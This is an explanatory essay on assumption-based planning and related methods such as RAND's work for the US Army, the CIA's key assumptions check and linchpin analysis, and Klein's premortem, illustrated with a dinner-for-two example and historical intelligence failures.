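# Assumption-based planning and other methods for finding the hidden premises of a plan

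## What counts as an assumption, and where these methods came from

Assumption-based planning (ABP) is a method for testing an existing plan. Users identify the judgments about the world and the future on which the plan depends, ask which could turn out wrong, and decide what to do about them now. RAND, an American non-profit research institution, developed it for the US Army in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Other professions have methods with much the same purpose. Intelligence analysts use a key assumptions check to question the assumptions behind an estimate. Project teams run premortems, in which they suppose that their plan has already failed and write down why. Modellers use sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs of a calculation to see how far the answer moves. Planners need such methods because they write down only some of their assumptions. They usually leave out the rest because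 they don't realise they are making them.

### A dinner for two

Dewar, the mathematician who led the method's development at RAND, explains the idea in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) with a plan for a quiet dinner for two on Friday, on the patio of a nice restaurant. His other examples come mostly from armies and companies, but the dinner has all the parts that matter. The plan depends on assumptions that a nervous host would probably think of: both diners are free on Friday, the restaurant has a patio table for them, the evening will be warm and dry, traffic will not delay them, and the bill is affordable.

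The assumption about the menu is easier to miss. The restaurant serves seafood, and the host takes it for granted that the guest will like it. If the guest hates seafood or is allergic to it, the evening will be ruined even if the weather and traffic are fine. The host can check by asking when inviting the guest. If the guest likes seafood, the plan is safer, and if not, the host books somewhere else.

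Dewar contrasts this with failures that no sensible amount of care would prevent, such as a mudslide, a family emergency, terrorists taking over the restaurant or a meteorite, and he does not ask hosts to prepare for them all. The seafood assumption, however, entered the plan when the host chose that restaurant. Dewar argues that surprises from a planner's own assumptions ought to be the most avoidable, which is why the book's subtitle is *A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises*.

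### What RAND counts as an assumption

The working definition comes from *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), an earlier RAND report with the same title as the book. It defines an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. The assertion may describe, evaluate, predict or explain. Dewar and colleagues deliberately left validity out of the definition, so an assumption need not be doubtful or true.

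Their reason is that people cannot agree on where facts stop. That the sun has risen in the east for more than two centuries is a fact, and that it will go on doing so for the next two is a judgment, though a fairly safe one. Nobody quarrels over those. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" is more awkward, because it looks like a fact and rests on indirect measurement. "The Russian army will be the most significant military threat to the United States" is worse: some readers would call it plainly a judgment, and others would argue vehemently that it is a fact. Either assertion could turn out wrong, so RAND's planners treat both as assumptions, whatever anyone thinks of their standing. (The phrase about the future is a little too narrow for these examples, since a count of tanks is a claim about the present. The more useful reading covers any judgment about the world, now or later, on which a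 plan depends.)

The broad definition keeps a planning group from leaving out the beliefs it holds most firmly, as it would if it first had to decide which beliefs were facts and list only the rest. Dewar and colleagues most want those beliefs on the list, because they expect the worst disruption from judgments that an organisation has come to treat as facts. But the definition also covers nearly everything, including physical laws and the position of the tectonic plates, so planners need some way of shortening the list afterwards.

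The 1993 report also classifies assumptions by how they enter a plan. An explicit assumption is one the planners state. It is directed if a higher authority imposes it, as when a headquarters tells its staff to assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years. It is elected if the planners choose it, as in "We are assuming no major nuclear exchange occurs in the planning period."

An implicit assumption is one that a plan needs but does not state. Dewar and colleagues describe two kinds, unrecognised and suppressed, and take an example of each from AirLand Battle-Future, a draft concept for how the Army would fight in the future. Its writers assumed, without noticing, that the United States would have at least parity with any enemy in long-range weapons, so this assumption was unrecognised. They also assumed that a separate US Army would still exist 15 years later. RAND classes this assumption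 as suppressed because the writers left it out deliberately, presumably to avoid raising the question of whether there should be an Army in a paper on Army doctrine.

A reviewer has to handle overlooked and suppressed assumptions differently. Dewar reports from his own consulting that planners can be astonished when an outsider points out an assumption they overlooked. Planners who suppressed an assumption already know about it, so the difficulty is getting them to discuss it. Dewar and colleagues call their method "agnostic" on whether suppressed assumptions should stay suppressed, but they recommend looking at them from time to time, in private if necessary.

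People can also lose sight of an assumption after stating it. Dewar describes organisations that carry out a strategy successfully and then forget what made it work, until the original assumptions survive only in standard procedures and habits. By then everybody accepts them, which makes them hard to challenge. Planning also creates new assumptions. Dewar imagines a manufacturer whose competitor is about to make the same product at equal quality and lower cost. The manufacturer responds by rebuilding its factory in a novel way, which stretches its finances. It now depends on interest rates staying stable for three years. That assumption was not part of the original threat, and the managers, excited about the new factory, may never write it down.

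### Load-bearing and vulnerable

Any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, and most are harmless. Dewar identifies the dangerous ones by two properties. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it within the planning horizon, the furthest date that the plan considers. For the dinner, the horizon is Friday night. The definition needs a horizon because every assumption is vulnerable given enough time. RAND's reports of 1992 and 1993 used the word "important" for load-bearing assumptions, which Dewar and colleagues admitted was not its usual sense. Dewar's book replaced it with "load-bearing".

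How load-bearing an assumption is and how vulnerable it is vary independently. The dinner can't happen without the guest, so the assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing whoever the guest is. That assumption is very vulnerable on a first date but pretty solid if the dinner is for a spouse's birthday.

The chance of rain on Friday, by contrast, does not depend on the restaurant, but the effect of rain on the plan does. If there are free tables indoors, the couple loses little more than a nice view, whereas if the restaurant has only a patio, rain ends the plan. How much an assumption matters therefore depends on the plan, and two people planning different evenings could rightly disagree about whether dry weather matters.

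Dewar's examples fill three cells of a four-cell grid, though he does not arrange them that way. The bank card example, added here, fills the fourth.

| | Vulnerable before Friday night | Not vulnerable before Friday night |
|---|---|---|
| **Load-bearing** | The guest on a first date will be free. | The spouse will be free on his or her own birthday. |
| **Not load-bearing** | The evening will be dry (the restaurant also has free tables indoors). | The restaurant will accept a bank card (the host also carries cash). |

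The seafood assumption belongs in the top left cell with the first date. The host knows to ask whether the guest is free and will get an answer in time, but nobody has asked about seafood. The grid does not show whether an assumption is explicit or implicit. Dewar's method is designed to find assumptions that are load-bearing, vulnerable and implicit.

### The Army's thirty-year plan

RAND came to assumption-based planning through its work on improving the US Army's long-range planning. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which writes the Army's fighting doctrine, ran a planning exercise called Army 21 that looked up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, trace RAND's work back to 1987.

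The Army's planners were then using what RAND calls trend-based planning. They gathered data on trends, projected them forward, and picked out the important ones. They used these to build a most likely future world, perhaps with a few variations, and planned for it. Dewar and colleagues think this is a good foundation for planning when the most likely world has something like a 50 per cent chance or better of coming about. The Army was in roughly that position for much of the Cold War, because it could be reasonably sure that the Soviet Union would remain the dominant threat for another 10 or 20 years. The Army's purpose usually became uncertain only 25 or more years out.

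A 30-year exercise would have strained the method even in calmer times. In another RAND study, *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, Ben-Horin and Schwarz critically reviewed Army 21 and proposed that work on the period 30 to 40 years out should compare a range of visions to stimulate thought, because projections at that distance are "necessarily highly speculative". After the Soviet empire collapsed, the near term became highly uncertain too. Even the most likely world might now have a probability far below one half, so a plan built on it alone would be a gamble. Companies often take such gambles, but Dewar and colleagues considered them intolerable in national security.

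Trend-based planners first ask what will happen in the world and then what it will do to the organisation. RAND's team started with the plan instead, because they could learn its assumptions by reading documents and questioning the authors, as they did with the two dozen or so they found in the Army's draft concept. They then asked which of these assumptions future events could plausibly make false. They could do this without guessing which future was most likely, because they only needed to find the futures that would hurt the plan.

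The approach also improved on the usual remedy for a doubtful forecast, which was to plan for a worst case that included every known threat. That plan lumped the threats together, so when one receded, planners had to repeat the whole exercise to learn which precautions they could drop. RAND's method ties each warning sign (called a signpost) and each precaution to a particular assumption, so planners can see which actions to change when an assumption changes.

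ABP does not produce a plan. Dewar and colleagues deliberately left out planning for the case in which every assumption holds, which requires detailed schedules and equipment lists. They thought that when an organisation's goals are themselves in doubt, such detail would keep planners from considering other goals, so they left that part to the larger planning system around ABP. Dewar calls ABP a "post-planning" tool because it needs somebody else's plan to work on. By 2002 he could list users in all the main US armed services and at least two foreign militaries, along with a large water district, a small specialty shop and a Fortune 100 company.

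### Linchpins at the CIA

The CIA reached similar ideas through a failure. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, recounts that in the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the agency's analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term, because they assumed it needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. Analysts shared this assumption so widely that they rarely examined it, and they did not openly recognise how heavily their conclusion depended on it. In Dewar's terms, they missed both that the assumption was vulnerable and that it was load-bearing.

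Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1993 to 1996, argued for reform on these grounds. Davis, in his introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes MacEachin spending weekends reading papers the directorate had published. MacEachin roughly estimated that a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument behind their judgments and another third had a flawed one. He complained that analysts were competing to control the bottom line when they should have been showing what supported it.

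His remedy was linchpin analysis. The analyst first names the drivers, which are the factors most likely to decide how a situation turns out, and then spells out in the paper the linchpins, which are the assumptions made about those drivers. In the Kuwait case, the driver would have been Iraq's exhaustion and the linchpin the belief that recovery would take years. Above all, MacEachin wanted readers to know where the evidence for a linchpin was thin, or where the analyst had none and was extrapolating from past practice. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who had headed a methodology unit there, had already written in 1980 that managers should encourage papers that make their assumptions and chains of inference plain.

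Intelligence analysts use the method to find the assumptions behind a conclusion, such as an estimate of what Iraq will do, while planners use RAND's version to find those behind a course of action. The two groups identify and write out these assumptions in nearly the same way.

MacEachin had the standards taught in a course called Tradecraft 2000, which nearly all the directorate's managers and analysts attended in 1996 and 1997. In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, as its new government had promised during its campaign, and the CIA did not predict the tests. Two official inquiries again found that managers and analysts had paid too little attention to testing assumptions. One of them, by the CIA's inspector general, cited the pressure on analysts to be quick, brief and decisive. Since almost everyone had taken the course, it seems likely that analysts knew how to test assumptions but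 had neither the time nor much encouragement to do it.

A larger failure led to wider use of these methods. American agencies judged before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but the invaders found no stockpiles. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, report that the agencies increased their use of structured analytic techniques afterward. These are step-by-step procedures that analysts learn to make their reasoning visible, and they include the key assumptions check. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* is one manual of such techniques, and the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a companion for its own foundation courses, also titled *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008).

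The table lists these methods and related ones from other fields. Devil's advocates, red teams and competing teams share a row because all three get people to argue or reason against the prevailing view.

| Method | Who uses it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption-based planning | Armed services, companies, public bodies | A finished or nearly finished plan | Load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions, with warning signs and precautions for each |
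| Key assumptions check, linchpin analysis | Intelligence analysts | A judgment and the reasoning behind it | A written list of the assumptions that hold the judgment up |
| Military planning tests | Military staffs | The assumptions in a draft plan | A shorter list of assumptions that the plan really needs |
| Premortem | Project teams | A plan, and the supposition that it has failed | Reasons for the failure |
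| Devil's advocacy, red teams, competing teams | Intelligence agencies, armed forces, companies | A view that a group holds firmly | The case against it, or a rival assessment |
| Sensitivity analysis | Engineers, economists, policy modellers | A calculation and its inputs | How much the result changes when an input changes |

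## Reading the plan and questioning the planners

The first step of assumption-based planning is to write down the assumptions a plan depends on, including the unstated ones. This is easy when planners write "The world will be like this, therefore we plan to do that," but they rarely do. They usually describe the future in one part of a document and their intentions in another, and leave readers to work out which intentions are based on which expectations. In their 1993 report, Dewar and colleagues explain how a reader can infer the expectations from the intentions.

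### Working backwards from a choice

The reader picks a statement about what the organisation will do and asks what would have to be true for that action to make sense. For example, booking a seafood restaurant for a guest makes sense only if the guest eats seafood, so a reader can infer the host's assumption from the booking alone.

Some statements in a plan reveal much more about its assumptions than others. Dewar and colleagues compare two that an army might make, "We will stress offensive operations" and "We will produce the highest quality soldiers." The second reveals almost nothing, because no army would aim to produce bad soldiers, whatever it expected of the future. But an army that stresses attack has rejected a real alternative, defence, probably because it sees something about the world that it can exploit.

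Wording alone does not show whether a statement in a plan is a choice. A promise of excellent soldiers is a choice if the army is accepting fewer soldiers in order to get better ones, and the reader can then ask in what sort of war that would be an advantage. A quick test is whether a competent planner could have written the opposite.

A choice in a plan usually has several possible explanations. An army might stress attack because it expects its enemies to be weakest early in a war, because it expects the public at home to lose patience with a long one, or because its generals have always preferred attacking. The reader can't tell which from the sentence that states the choice, so working backwards from the choice mostly produces good questions to ask the planners.

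Planners can also reveal an assumption by doing nothing. In later work for the Army, Dewar and colleagues imagine planners who state that Russia could become a superpower again within the planning horizon. If these planners respond by paying for heavy forces, nuclear weapons and troops in Europe, they evidently take the possibility seriously. If they change nothing, they are treating it as unlikely, despite what they wrote.

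An analyst needs a longer argument to show that a plan contains an implicit assumption, because the planners never wrote it down and may deny making it. RAND's example comes from AirLand Battle-Future, the Army's draft concept. Simply announcing that the concept assumed American long-range weapons would be militarily effective would probably start a quarrel. Instead, the analyst goes through the documents and notes the ways the concept relies on those weapons, works out how it would suffer if they performed badly, and checks whether the planners ever discuss what to do in that event. RAND calls this a weight-of-evidence argument.

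A planner's silence about something suggests an implicit assumption only if the plan depends heavily on that thing. Planners also don't discuss what they would do if the tectonic plates moved, and nobody should read anything into that. Showing that a plan rests on an unstated assumption takes detailed knowledge of the organisation, but Dewar and colleagues expect implicit assumptions to be the most fruitful to find. Their examples of assumptions that people recognised only in retrospect range from the humorous (salt-shaker tops are always screwed on tightly) to the deadly (the enemy cannot possibly approach by that route).

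### Twenty-three assumptions in a draft concept

RAND's main worked example is Army 21, the long-range planning exercise. The team first had to decide which document to read. The Army had a 1986 field manual but was about to revise it to account for the Gulf War and the changes in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe.

Dewar and colleagues generally prefer to start from a plan for the future rather than from current operations. Once events have broken one of the assumptions behind current operations, people find it hard to think about the original assumptions. Current operations also often mix old plans with improvised adjustments, so the reasons for them are less likely to be written down. The team therefore chose AirLand Battle-Future, although the Army was still evaluating it. The draft kept changing, and the Army later renamed it, so the team used only documents published by September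 1990.

From these documents the analysts gleaned about two dozen assumptions, slightly over half of which the authors had stated outright. They then discussed the list with the authors, who worked at the Army's Combined Arms Center at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas and had reached a pause in their drafting. The two groups agreed on 23 assumptions, of which 15 were explicit and eight implicit. The 1993 report prints nine of them, which read in paraphrase:

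- The Army will operate jointly with the other services.
- Some potential enemies will have significant quantities of high-quality weapons, as sophisticated as American ones or more so.
- The Army will not keep large forces stationed where conflict is of greatest concern.
- The Army will prefer nonlinear operations (fighting without a continuous front line) because they take advantage of its strengths.
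- Battlefields will be nonlinear, and opposing forces will unavoidably intermingle.
- The enemy may come from anywhere, but more likely from a less developed country.
- The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility.
- American long-range weapons will be militarily effective.
- The Army will continue to play a primary role in maintaining global stability.

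Seeing the assumptions together before ranking them can reveal possible conflicts. The authors expected some enemies to have weapons as good as American ones or better, but they also needed at least rough parity in long-range weapons. These could both be true, for instance if the enemies' best weapons were of other kinds, but someone would have to make that case. The possible conflict is easy to miss when the two assumptions are in different chapters, and even easier when one of them is unwritten.

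The list also mixes the Army's own preferences with claims about the outside world. The Army can change its preference for nonlinear operations, but it can't decide what weapons its enemies will buy. RAND was mainly interested in assumptions about matters the Army had little or no control over. At this stage, its analysts did not ask whether the doctrine was a good response to the conditions the planners assumed, since planners can be right about those conditions and still respond badly.

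Looking back at the nine assumptions, Dewar and colleagues thought that arguably only the implicit ones, including both about long-range weapons, were load-bearing. The other implicit assumptions on the full list may have been less interesting, but in this sample, reading and interviewing turned up load-bearing assumptions that copying the planners' own list would have missed.

Dewar told the story of the long-range weapons differently in his 2002 book. There he dates the discovery to 1987 and describes the assumption as the United States keeping its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. He adds that, after RAND identified the assumption, the doctrine changed to address the importance of keeping that lead. The two accounts may concern different drafts, since RAND's work on Army 21 began in 1987. An enemy catching up would undermine a plan that needs a lead but not one that needs only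 parity, so an analyst who records the wrong version will watch for the wrong event.

### Supplying the missing "therefore"

In 1995 the Army asked RAND to examine Force XXI, its concept for operations in the early twenty-first century, over a planning horizon of 15 to 20 years. Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) explain in a short RAND brief that the concept was unfinished, so the team added a "rationalization" step, in which it tried to connect what the concept's authors expected of the world with the actions they recommended.

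Dewar and colleagues first searched the main document, a pamphlet of August 1994, electronically for the word "will", which appears more than 470 times. Army writers tend to use "will" both for statements about the world, such as "Change will be constant", and for statements about the Army, such as "Doctrine will be less prescriptive". The analysts gathered the remaining statements from sentences with words such as "must", which appears 93 times, and "can" and "may", which appear about 45 times each. "Therefore" appears five times and "accordingly" twice, so readers had to make nearly all the connections between statements themselves.

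The analysts combined similar statements and then looked for an action that responded to each expectation about the world. The two sentences just quoted make a pair, because an army that expects constant change has a reason to write looser doctrine. The team could then see which expectations the authors had acted on and which actions had a stated reason.

An expectation with no matching action usually meant that the authors still had a decision to make. For example, they expected operations other than war to need a lot of manpower but had planned nothing in response. When the analysts asked, the Army's experts on the concept said they had discussed several answers and chosen none. Another such expectation was that Asia would require more attention than any other region. The concept's writers explained that one person had suggested this in a comment on a draft, and the Army's planners widely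 rejected the idea when RAND raised it with them.

Dewar and colleagues were more interested in actions with no stated reason. Organisations rarely act without a reason, so an unexplained action is a good place to look for an implicit assumption. The Army planned to give every new system it acquired a direct link from sensors to weapons, without explaining why. The analysts wrote down the reason they inferred, which was that the shorter the time between detecting a target and shooting at it, the better. Writing down even an assumption that looks this obvious helps a reader see that it might fail, because soldiers who can shoot fast enough may not have time to check whether the target is on their own side.

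The Army also planned better measures to prevent its soldiers from killing one another, again without giving a reason. The analysts inferred that the authors expected friend and foe to become harder to tell apart on a thinly populated battlefield, and the public to tolerate fewer casualties from American fire. Preventing such deaths is an old aim, and the authors may simply have carried it over. RAND recorded it anyway because the Force XXI concept might be making the problem worse.

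A word search can find only what the authors wrote, and a search for "will" would miss assumptions they worded differently. The search was useful to RAND mainly because it laid out all the pieces so that the analysts could see the gaps. The analysts also inferred some implicit assumptions from their general impression of the documents, without a procedure that another team could repeat.

### What the authors can confirm

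The text of the plan is the most direct evidence, but RAND's analysts also draw on speeches, articles and testimony about the plan, the studies that came before it, and what people say in meetings. Above all, they talk to the plan's authors. Dewar suggests opening an interview by asking for general impressions of the plan, so that people can air any complaints first. The interviewer can then go through the main decisions and ask what would have to be true for each to be a good one.

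Planners' reactions can be informative. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans, late in 2000, appeared to assume that the economy would go on booming for the foreseeable future. When RAND's team suggested this to the head of planning, he was a bit taken aback, which surprised the team. He agreed it would be prudent to consider a couple of downturns, but the market turned before the company had finished doing so.

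For Force XXI, RAND's analysts wrote out 51 explicit assumptions and 21 implicit ones. They asked the pamphlet's main author and the office that maintained it whether each implicit assumption really underlay the concept. All of RAND's were confirmed, and the authors added some of their own.

Checking inferred assumptions with the planners is useful because a clever reader can attribute almost anything to a plan. But planners are poor judges of assumptions they have never noticed, and one who says "we never assumed that" may mean only that nobody discussed it. If the documents rely on the assumption throughout, the analyst has reason to keep it on the list despite the denial.

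Planners may also confirm that they made an assumption without seeing that it is wrong. The Force XXI planners acknowledged assuming that the Army could always force an enemy to accept battle. Planners elsewhere in the Army then pointed out that this might hold in a general war but not in operations other than war.

The Army had sent the whole list to 36 of its planning units, of which 30 replied. The covering instructions asked for comments and for any implicit assumptions that RAND had missed, and the planners supplied about three dozen. One was the fairly obvious assumption that the Army would be able to afford Force XXI. Dewar and colleagues also credit the planners with the assumption that the Army could successfully substitute technology for labour, which ended up among the 13 that reviewers considered most important and vulnerable. RAND had not yet confirmed with the authors that these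 additions underlay the concept, so some may not belong. Even so, the planners added more implicit assumptions than the RAND team had found, although the team was experienced in the method, had searched the documents systematically and had discussed the results with the authors.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts usually apply the same idea to a judgment of their own. The CIA's primer recommends a key assumptions check most strongly at the start of a project, when analysts have not yet built much on their assumptions, whereas RAND waits for a finished or nearly finished plan. The check has four steps:

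1. Review the current analytic line, meaning the judgment that the analysts now hold on the question.
2. Set out all the premises that the judgment depends on, including the unstated ones.
3. Challenge each premise.
4. Reduce the list to those that must be true for the judgment to stand.

The primer's method sensibly collects every assumption before discarding any, because an analyst who tries to name the important ones at once will name those already under debate. It gives much less help with the collecting than RAND's method does. None of its four steps corresponds to RAND's search for orphaned actions, because a judgment about the world may not contain any actions to trace back to assumptions. Analysts have to find the unstated premises by asking one another what they are taking for granted.

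The questioning has to cover premises that sound like established facts. In his foreword to Heuer's book, Douglas MacEachin, the head of analysis who brought linchpins to the CIA, describes forecasts that were logically valid, rested on solid expertise and won almost unanimous agreement, but were completely wrong because one plausible premise was false. Often, he writes, analysts had no direct evidence for that premise and had derived it from their own model of the situation, although information that should have made them question it was available. So a useful way to challenge a premise is to ask whether someone observed it or inferred it and, if they inferred it, from what.

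Analysts commonly mark each assumption as supported, uncertain or unsupported. The CIA's primer illustrates the benefit with the sniper attacks that killed ten people in and around Washington over three weeks in October 2002. Many people, including some investigators and the profilers who appeared on television, came to expect a white man acting alone, and the police searched for a white van or truck. Late that month, police arrested two black males, John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo, who had been travelling in a blue Chevrolet. The primer argues that an explicit check of assumptions could have prevented the suspect profile from narrowing so early.

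The table applies the three marks to assumptions held at the time. The marks are illustrative and reflect the evidence available before the arrests.

| Assumption about the sniper | What it rested on | Mark | What the arrests showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a man. | Nearly all earlier killers of this kind were men. | Supported | True |
| He is acting alone. | Earlier snipers had mostly acted alone. | Uncertain | False |
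| He is white. | Profilers' expectations from earlier cases | Uncertain | False |
| He drives a white van or truck. | Witnesses' reports of a very common type of vehicle | Uncertain | False |
| He has military training. | The accuracy of the shots | Unsupported | True of Muhammad, an Army veteran, but not of Malvo |

The marks grade the evidence for an assumption and do not predict whether it will turn out true. The guess about military training had the weakest support in the table and was half right, while three better-supported guesses were wrong. The marks help planners decide how much to rely on each assumption. Police who treat the white van as certain will wave other cars through and collect no evidence about them. The assumption then continues to look sound because the people acting on it have stopped looking for evidence against it.

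The primer's case relies on hindsight, though. Nobody ran the check in October 2002, and a team that had run it would still have needed someone to think to write down "he is acting alone", which is easy to take for granted once everybody is saying "the sniper". Loosening the profile would also have made it harder to focus the search. The police could not stop every car around Washington, and the white van, though an uncertain lead, gave them somewhere to start. A sensible team would probably have kept looking for the van while telling officers not to rule out other vehicles.

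### Assumptions inside the question

The Defense Intelligence Agency's companion to the CIA primer leaves out the key assumptions check because it repeats the primer's techniques only where the agency used them slightly differently. The agency's analysts address hidden assumptions earlier, when they decide what question they are answering.

The agency warns against questions that contain an assumption, such as "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" An analyst could answer at length without considering whether China will launch any rockets. The agency also warns against questions that contain the solution, such as "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" A key assumptions check on that question might produce a long list of premises about factories, roads and hiding places, all of which assume that the weapons existed. The presidential commission on the Iraq failure,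 quoted in a RAND study, found that analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions".

To get the assumption out of the question, the agency's analysts reword it without changing its meaning, reverse it, and make it broader or narrower. They also ask "why" of the question, turn the answer into a new question, and repeat until they think they have reached the real problem. According to the handbook, this takes five to ten minutes with practice. Reversing the Iraqi question gives something like "Does Iraq have any such weapons?", the question analysts most needed to ask.

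The agency also tells analysts to recheck the quality of their information periodically, so that assumptions and weak judgments don't come to be treated as facts. Its treatment is narrower than the CIA's, since an analyst can word the question well and still base the answer on a bad premise. But the CIA's check starts from the current judgment, after somebody has already chosen the question, so analysts have good reason to do both.

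### Where listing breaks down

Dewar and colleagues say that planners can't know when they have found every assumption, although more thorough and thoughtful planners will find more. Their main remedy is to repeat the exercise. An important assumption stays on the list for the next planning cycle unless events make it obsolete, so the list tends to grow and the organisation comes to know its assumptions better.

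They also argue that spending time on the most important assumptions already found matters much more than finding every assumption in one cycle. This is reasonable advice about effort, because a list that nobody acts on is worth little. It is less reassuring about the missed assumptions, because planners can't compare them with the ones they found. Repetition helps most if the readers, the questions or the state of the world change between cycles, since the same staff rereading the same plan will probably list the same assumptions.

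Lists can also grow too long to use. Dewar and colleagues set no limit, but they say that 2,000 important assumptions are clearly too many. If planners must shorten a list, they raise the standard for importance and drop whatever no longer meets it. Dewar and colleagues want them to do this only in extreme circumstances, and preferably to wait until the next step, which removes the assumptions that are not vulnerable. They also want the organisation's leaders to share in the decision or authorise it. Planners are responsible for pointing out threats and leaders for choosing which to act on, so a planner who quietly deletes an assumption makes a choice that belongs to the leaders.

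Other groups can hardly list any assumptions. According to BetterEvaluation's *Assumption based planning tool*, a page on a website that collects evaluation methods, the evaluator Bob Williams modified RAND's method because most people are unable to work with assumptions. He combined it with force field analysis, which looks at what pushes a change along and what holds it back. Users of his flow chart say what they want to happen and then work through what might help or hinder it. A manager who can't answer "What are you assuming about the suppliers?" may easily answer "What could hold this up?" with "late deliveries", which reveals the assumption that the suppliers will deliver on time. But people will mention obstacles they can already imagine, so the tool probably finds fewer of the assumptions that no one has noticed.

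Politics can shorten a list too, because planners may suppress an assumption that their organisation would rather not discuss. Dewar and colleagues treat politics as one more view of which assumptions matter, and not always a harmful one. They recall that the Army's bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare in the 1920s, and only the political skill of some officers kept it alive. They recommend that planners list assumptions as "apolitically" as they can. If leaders then remove one, people can at least see where politics entered, and dissenters have a place to make their case. An organisation can restrict a sensitive list to its planners and decision-makers, but it then loses the readers most likely to notice what is missing.

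Groups whose members share a blind spot are harder to help. The CIA's primer lists strategic assumptions that went unchallenged, including that Japan would avoid all-out war in 1941, that China would not cross the Yalu River in 1950, during the Korean War, and that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba in 1962. Any of these would have been easy to write down. But when everyone in the room believes a premise, they may not notice it, and if someone does write it down, the others may mark it as supported and move on. The primer warns that seasoned analysts may be more prone to this because their expertise and past successes reinforce their existing views. The most experienced people available are therefore not necessarily the safest choice to run the check.

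Agreement within a group can't show that its list of assumptions is complete. RAND's analysts and the people who wrote the doctrine agreed on the 23 assumptions in the Army 21 list, which is good evidence that the concept depended on them, but both groups could have overlooked others.

For this reason Dewar recommends having outsiders review the list of assumptions. Planners often can't gather people with different perspectives for long enough to write a plan together, and such people may not share a technical language, but an outsider can read the list in an afternoon. Dewar suggests presenting it with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." A fresh reader then tends to add an assumption that seems obvious but is missing, and Dewar reports that planners find some of their most critical implicit assumptions this way.

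Inviting additions seems to matter as much as the list itself. A junior reader may be reluctant to question a document headed "Planning assumptions" because it looks finished, but if the planners admit they may have missed something, the reader knows that additions are welcome. Noticing a gap in a list of 20 items also takes less knowledge of the plan than writing the list. The Force XXI planners did this when they added their three dozen. A facilitator can also group people's suggestions under headings and send the groups back to them, because a heading with only one item under it may prompt another.

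Planners could also use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as an outside reader by asking it which assumptions a plan leaves unstated. A long answer would prove little, because most of a plan's assumptions are harmless. To test a model, researchers would need plans whose implicit assumptions someone has already confirmed with the authors. RAND's published lists for Force XXI come close to meeting this need, and a researcher could count how many of the 21 implicit assumptions a model finds in the Army's pamphlet.

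The score would be hard to interpret. RAND published those lists in the 1990s, so they may be in a model's training data, and the model could repeat them without inferring anything. The lists are also incomplete, as the planners' additions showed, so an assumption that appears only in the model's answer could be a mistake or one that everybody else missed. To find out which, a researcher would have to go back to the authors and the documents, as RAND did. A model trained on the same books and doctrine that the planners learned from may also make the same unstated assumptions.

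## Premortems, devil's advocates and opposing teams

An analyst who reads a plan closely and questions the planners can still miss a premise that people doubt but don't mention, or have never thought about. Several methods are meant to bring out such premises by giving people a different task. In a premortem, they imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. In devil's advocacy, one of them attacks the plan. In dialectical inquiry, they build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and debate the two.

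### Explaining a failure in advance

Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the premortem, once used a workshop to show why he thinks people need it. McDermott (2023), who took part, recalls that Klein gave participants time to read the agenda and then invited questions or comments. Nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but had explained them away, and he did not realise that the silence was part of the lesson.

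The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout for American forecasters based on Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, gives the steps:

1. The team members make sure they know the plan.
2. They set aside about an hour, and each person takes a few sheets of paper.
3. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has failed completely and embarrassingly. The ball does not show why.
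4. Each person spends three minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure.
5. Going round the room, each person reads out one reason at a time until nobody has any left, and a facilitator writes them all on a whiteboard.
6. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and arranges another meeting for the rest.
7. Every three or four months, the team takes out the list and checks whether any of the problems are emerging.

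In an ordinary review, a critic has to suggest that the plan might fail, in front of colleagues who are committed to it. In a premortem, the leader has already said that it failed, so the critic only has to help explain why. Klein thinks a premortem would also help someone working alone. He believes that people do worry about what could go wrong, but unconsciously limit their thinking because they still assume the plan will work.

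Klein's examples are mostly about things that somebody already knew. Collins retells one in *The premortem*, about a team writing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops people had in the field. The developers turned out to know a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the team used it. In the other example, a research team realised it would not have time to prepare its business case before a corporate review, which nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute kickoff meeting.

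"The software will run on the laptops" is a load-bearing assumption that the team's plan evidently did not state, but one person in the room knew it was false. The premortem brought out what that person knew, which is very useful but different from leading a group to a premise that none of its members had ever doubted. McKinsey's *Premortems* gives a similar example. A technology company ran the exercise on an analytics system for an aviation programme, and the biggest problems it found were getting resources and senior approval quickly and overcoming people's resistance to learning a new system. Anyone who has worked in a large organisation could have named those problems, though they might not have raised them at a launch meeting.

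A premortem produces reasons for failure, so a team looking for assumptions has to restate each reason as the assumption it contradicts. If the dinner for two failed because the guest was allergic to seafood, the plan assumed that the guest could eat it. If it failed because a meteorite hit the restaurant, the plan assumed that none would. People told to imagine a disaster will supply both plausible and far-fetched reasons, so the team then has to sort the resulting assumptions.

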